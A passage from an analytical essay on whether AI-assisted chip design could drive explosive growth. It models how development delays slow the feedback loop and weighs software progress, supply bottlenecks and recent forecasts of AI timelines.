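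Who gains power also depends on the scenario. A software explosion would favour whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms, probably in the United States. If progress needed new chip technology, suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence. If it needed many more factories, countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, would gain influence.

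### How a delay slows growth

A simple model separates the effect of the delay from everything else. Let *x*(*t*) be AI's ability to improve chips at time *t*. Suppose that the rate of improvement today depends on the ability AI had *L* years ago, because later advances are still in design or manufacture:

*x*′(*t*) = *a* · *x*(*t* − *L*)

The constant *a* is the strength of the loop, meaning how much improvement per year each unit of ability produces. To find the steady growth rate *r*, substitute *x* = e^(*rt*). The left side becomes *r*e^(*rt*) and the right side becomes *a*e^(*rt*)e^(−*rL*). Dividing both by e^(*rt*) gives:

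*r* = *a* · e^(−*rL*)

Because *r* appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve numerically. With *a* = 1 per year and a delay of one year, *r* is 0.567, since e^(−0.567) is also 0.567. Ability then grows by a factor of e^0.567, or about 1.8, each year.

| Delay | Example | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.7× | 8 months |
| 3 months | Training a new model | 2.3× | 10 months |
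| 12 months | | 1.8× | 15 months |
| 14 months | Rubin after tape-out, with instant design | 1.7× | 16 months |
| 19.5 months | A three-year project with design four times faster | 1.6× | 18 months |
| 36 months | A three-year project today | 1.4× | 24 months |

All the rows use the same *a*, although real loops surely differ in strength. In this model, the delay never stops growth, but a three-year delay makes each doubling take almost three times as long.

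A delay slows a stronger loop even more. If AI became ten times as good at turning ability into better chips, *a* would be 10, and ability would grow about 22,000-fold in a year with no delay, 5.7-fold with a one-year delay, and only 2.3-fold with a three-year delay. In this model, a designer ten times as good with today's three-year cycle makes slower progress than an ordinary one with no delay.

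When each chip generation helps to design the next, a shorter development time raises the growth rate as well as bringing every chip forward. If the gain per generation were fixed, it would only bring every chip forward once. Running more projects in parallel would not have the same effect as shortening development, because every project would still rely on AI running on chips from an earlier generation.

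### What the equation leaves out

The model treats each unit of ability as equally productive forever, but improvements usually become harder to find. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that the usual test for software is whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same. If quality more than doubles, progress accelerates because the next round starts with more than twice the effective research effort; if it less than doubles, progress slows down.

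Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of software output per doubling of research effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Because that range includes both acceleration and slowdown, they put the chance of acceleration at only about half. For hardware, they report that doubling all research inputs has historically produced about five doublings of computing per dollar. That is a strong return, but the inputs included laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, and the figure comes from decades when chips were further from physical limits.

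Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips of the current kind could improve about a hundredfold before reaching those limits. At the recent rate of 49% a year, this would take between 11 and 12 years, but a fast feedback loop would reach them sooner.

The equation also has no term for spending or factory capacity, which determine how many chips companies can install. The delay, *L*, may not stay constant, since AI could speed up testing, software and eventually manufacturing. But even if returns were high enough for runaway growth, the delay would restrain it. With a one-year delay, for example, improvement during 2028 depends only on what AI could do during 2027.

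Sceptics can cite Intel as a historical example of such a loop. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the writer Ramez Naam on how Intel's faster processors ran better simulations and better design software for developing the next processors. Growth continued without a sudden explosion. Intel's experience shows that feedback alone isn't enough to cause an explosion, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because Intel's computers assisted hundreds of human designers whose own abilities did not grow with each generation. In the model's terms, *a* was small, and AI that did most of the thinking could make it much larger.

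### Software progress on existing chips

Better software can also improve AI's ability to design chips, even without new chips. In the 14 months Rubin took after tape-out, a developer could run more than four three-month training rounds. If each round produced a substantially better model, AI could become far more capable before the first chip it designed went into service.

New software can also run on chips that are already installed. OpenAI describes its AI-written kernels for Jalapeño as a sign of a powerful new development loop. Gains from such software arrive within weeks, but they cannot continue indefinitely on the same chip.

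The main objection to the software-first view is that AI research needs chips. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers might have to wait for the same machines. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to that view. If the objection is correct, a slow chip cycle also slows software progress.

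Evidence from AI companies suggests that this bottleneck has not prevented a considerable speed-up in AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter post, quotes Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as saying that this doubling already includes the effects of scarce compute and diminishing returns. However, AI companies were adding chips throughout the period, so the estimate doesn't show how long the speed-up would last with a fixed number of chips.

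According to Axios, Jalapeño is not designed for training, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for the chips that train new models. But automated researchers are themselves models, and an inference chip like Jalapeño can run more of them as soon as it is switched on, without waiting for a new model. It adds less to experiments that need training chips.

### Supply limits if design became instant

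Some analysts think the number of chips will matter more than the speed of designing them. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel names logic chips, memory and power as the main bottlenecks. He expects ASML, which makes lithography machines, to become the greatest constraint by 2030. An AI that designed chips instantly could get more computing out of the wafers that existing machines expose, but it could not produce more machines.

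That could still be a lot, since moving from the H200 to the B300 nearly quadrupled the number of agents that a fixed supply of memory can support. Supply limits would therefore restrict the chip production loop much more than the chip technology loop, at least until designers ran out of such improvements.

It is less clear how tight the limits are over a decade. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, identifies a shortage of skilled people as the bottleneck and concludes that expanding factories alone is unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. This ceiling is far above what forecast growth would reach. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of rapid AI progress, expected the world to have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, after growth of 2.25 times a year. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, those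 chips would do about 3 × 10³⁰ operations in a year. If the stock kept growing 2.25 times a year until the end of 2034, it would do about 10³³ operations over the seven years, a thousandth of the ceiling. Even if the stock tripled every year, the total would stay below 10³⁴.

The shortage of people would therefore rule out only an expansion far beyond the current trend, and Negele and colleagues think a significant expansion is plausible. Their result is evidence against an explosive chip production loop, but it does not show that supply will hold AI back in the next few years. The present shortage of memory is better evidence for that.

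Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that existing trends in compute will continue until 2030. Among the most credible reasons it lists for a break in those trends are shortages of chips or energy, which would slow growth, and the automation of research, which would speed it up. Both could occur in the same period.

### Forecasts since the 2026 chip results

The most direct responses to Jalapeño came from people who build or analyse chips. Richard Ho told Tom's Hardware that every chip design team should be able to treat nine months as a new baseline, and that whether the time gets shorter still depends on what the team is trying to do. Infobae reports that the models OpenAI used late in the project could work directly in Verilog and were close to operating some design tools on their own. OpenAI thinks AI can also shorten the time from first chips to wider production by finding and fixing performance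 problems quickly.

Futurum was more cautious, pointing out that validation, yield, system integration and software all remained after the nine-month tape-out. It also cited Ho's own warning that agents designing hardware cannot simply write code, compile it and test it, as they do with software. OpenAI allowed 13 months between tape-out and first deployment, which supports Futurum's caution.

Forecasters of overall AI progress changed their views even more in November 2026, but they emphasised software research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. They changed their forecast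 because METR estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration.

Compute played a larger part in an earlier forecast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. At that pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would have taken place between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute to delay it further, not counting any help from AI research. The November forecast reflects how large that help now appears to be.

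In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He mainly argues that AI research resembles the mathematics in which AI has recently excelled, because researchers can try many ideas and measure which ones work. Chip design only partly fits this description, because a model can measure the speed of a rewritten circuit within hours, but it takes months to find out whether the finished chip works.

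In another Patel interview, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10–20% chance that software improvements alone, with a fixed amount of compute, would cause an explosion within three years. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely. Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down.

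These dates leave little room for hardware feedback. If architecture work on a chip begins in December 2026 and takes two to three years to reach large-scale use, the chip arrives between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. The chips that will supply most of the compute in 2027 have already taped out. A forecast of superhuman researchers in 2027 therefore has to depend on software and on chips already in the pipeline, and it would hardly change if chip design became instant tomorrow. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which leaves time for four to six complete rounds of chip development, so the length of each round matters much more to a forecast like that.

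### Observations that would separate these views

OpenAI's second chip, which was close to tape-out in September 2026, will provide an early measurement of the delay. If it takes as long as Jalapeño to go from tape-out to first deployment, it will arrive around the end of 2027. Deployment by summer 2027 would mean that OpenAI had cut several months from the work after tape-out, which faster circuit design does not shorten. AI could be one reason, but easier access to memory and the design team's experience could also explain the improvement.

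The gain per generation would show how strong the loop is. Rubin improved on the GB300's capacity for agents by about 1.9 times a year, slightly less than the previous step. If AI is becoming a much better chip designer, that rate should rise. Comparisons between chips with the same manufacturing process and memory would be the most informative, because new processes and memory improve chips regardless of who designs them. Jalapeño's second stepping could allow such a comparison once OpenAI has measured finished chips. If gains shrank over a series of revisions despite better models, that would suggest diminishing returns.

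Comparing the pace of a company's research with the growth of its chip supply would test the software-first view. If progress keeps accelerating while compute grows at its usual rate or more slowly, Kokotajlo's position is more likely to be right. If automated researchers increasingly wait for experiments, and each new cluster brings a burst of progress, forecasts of software progress will also have to account for the chip cycle.

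If supply were the limit, companies would tape out chips faster than foundries and memory makers could produce them, and rents for old chips would stay high even though better designs existed. If faster design instead led to rapid growth in installed compute without similar growth in wafers and memory, design would have been the tighter constraint.
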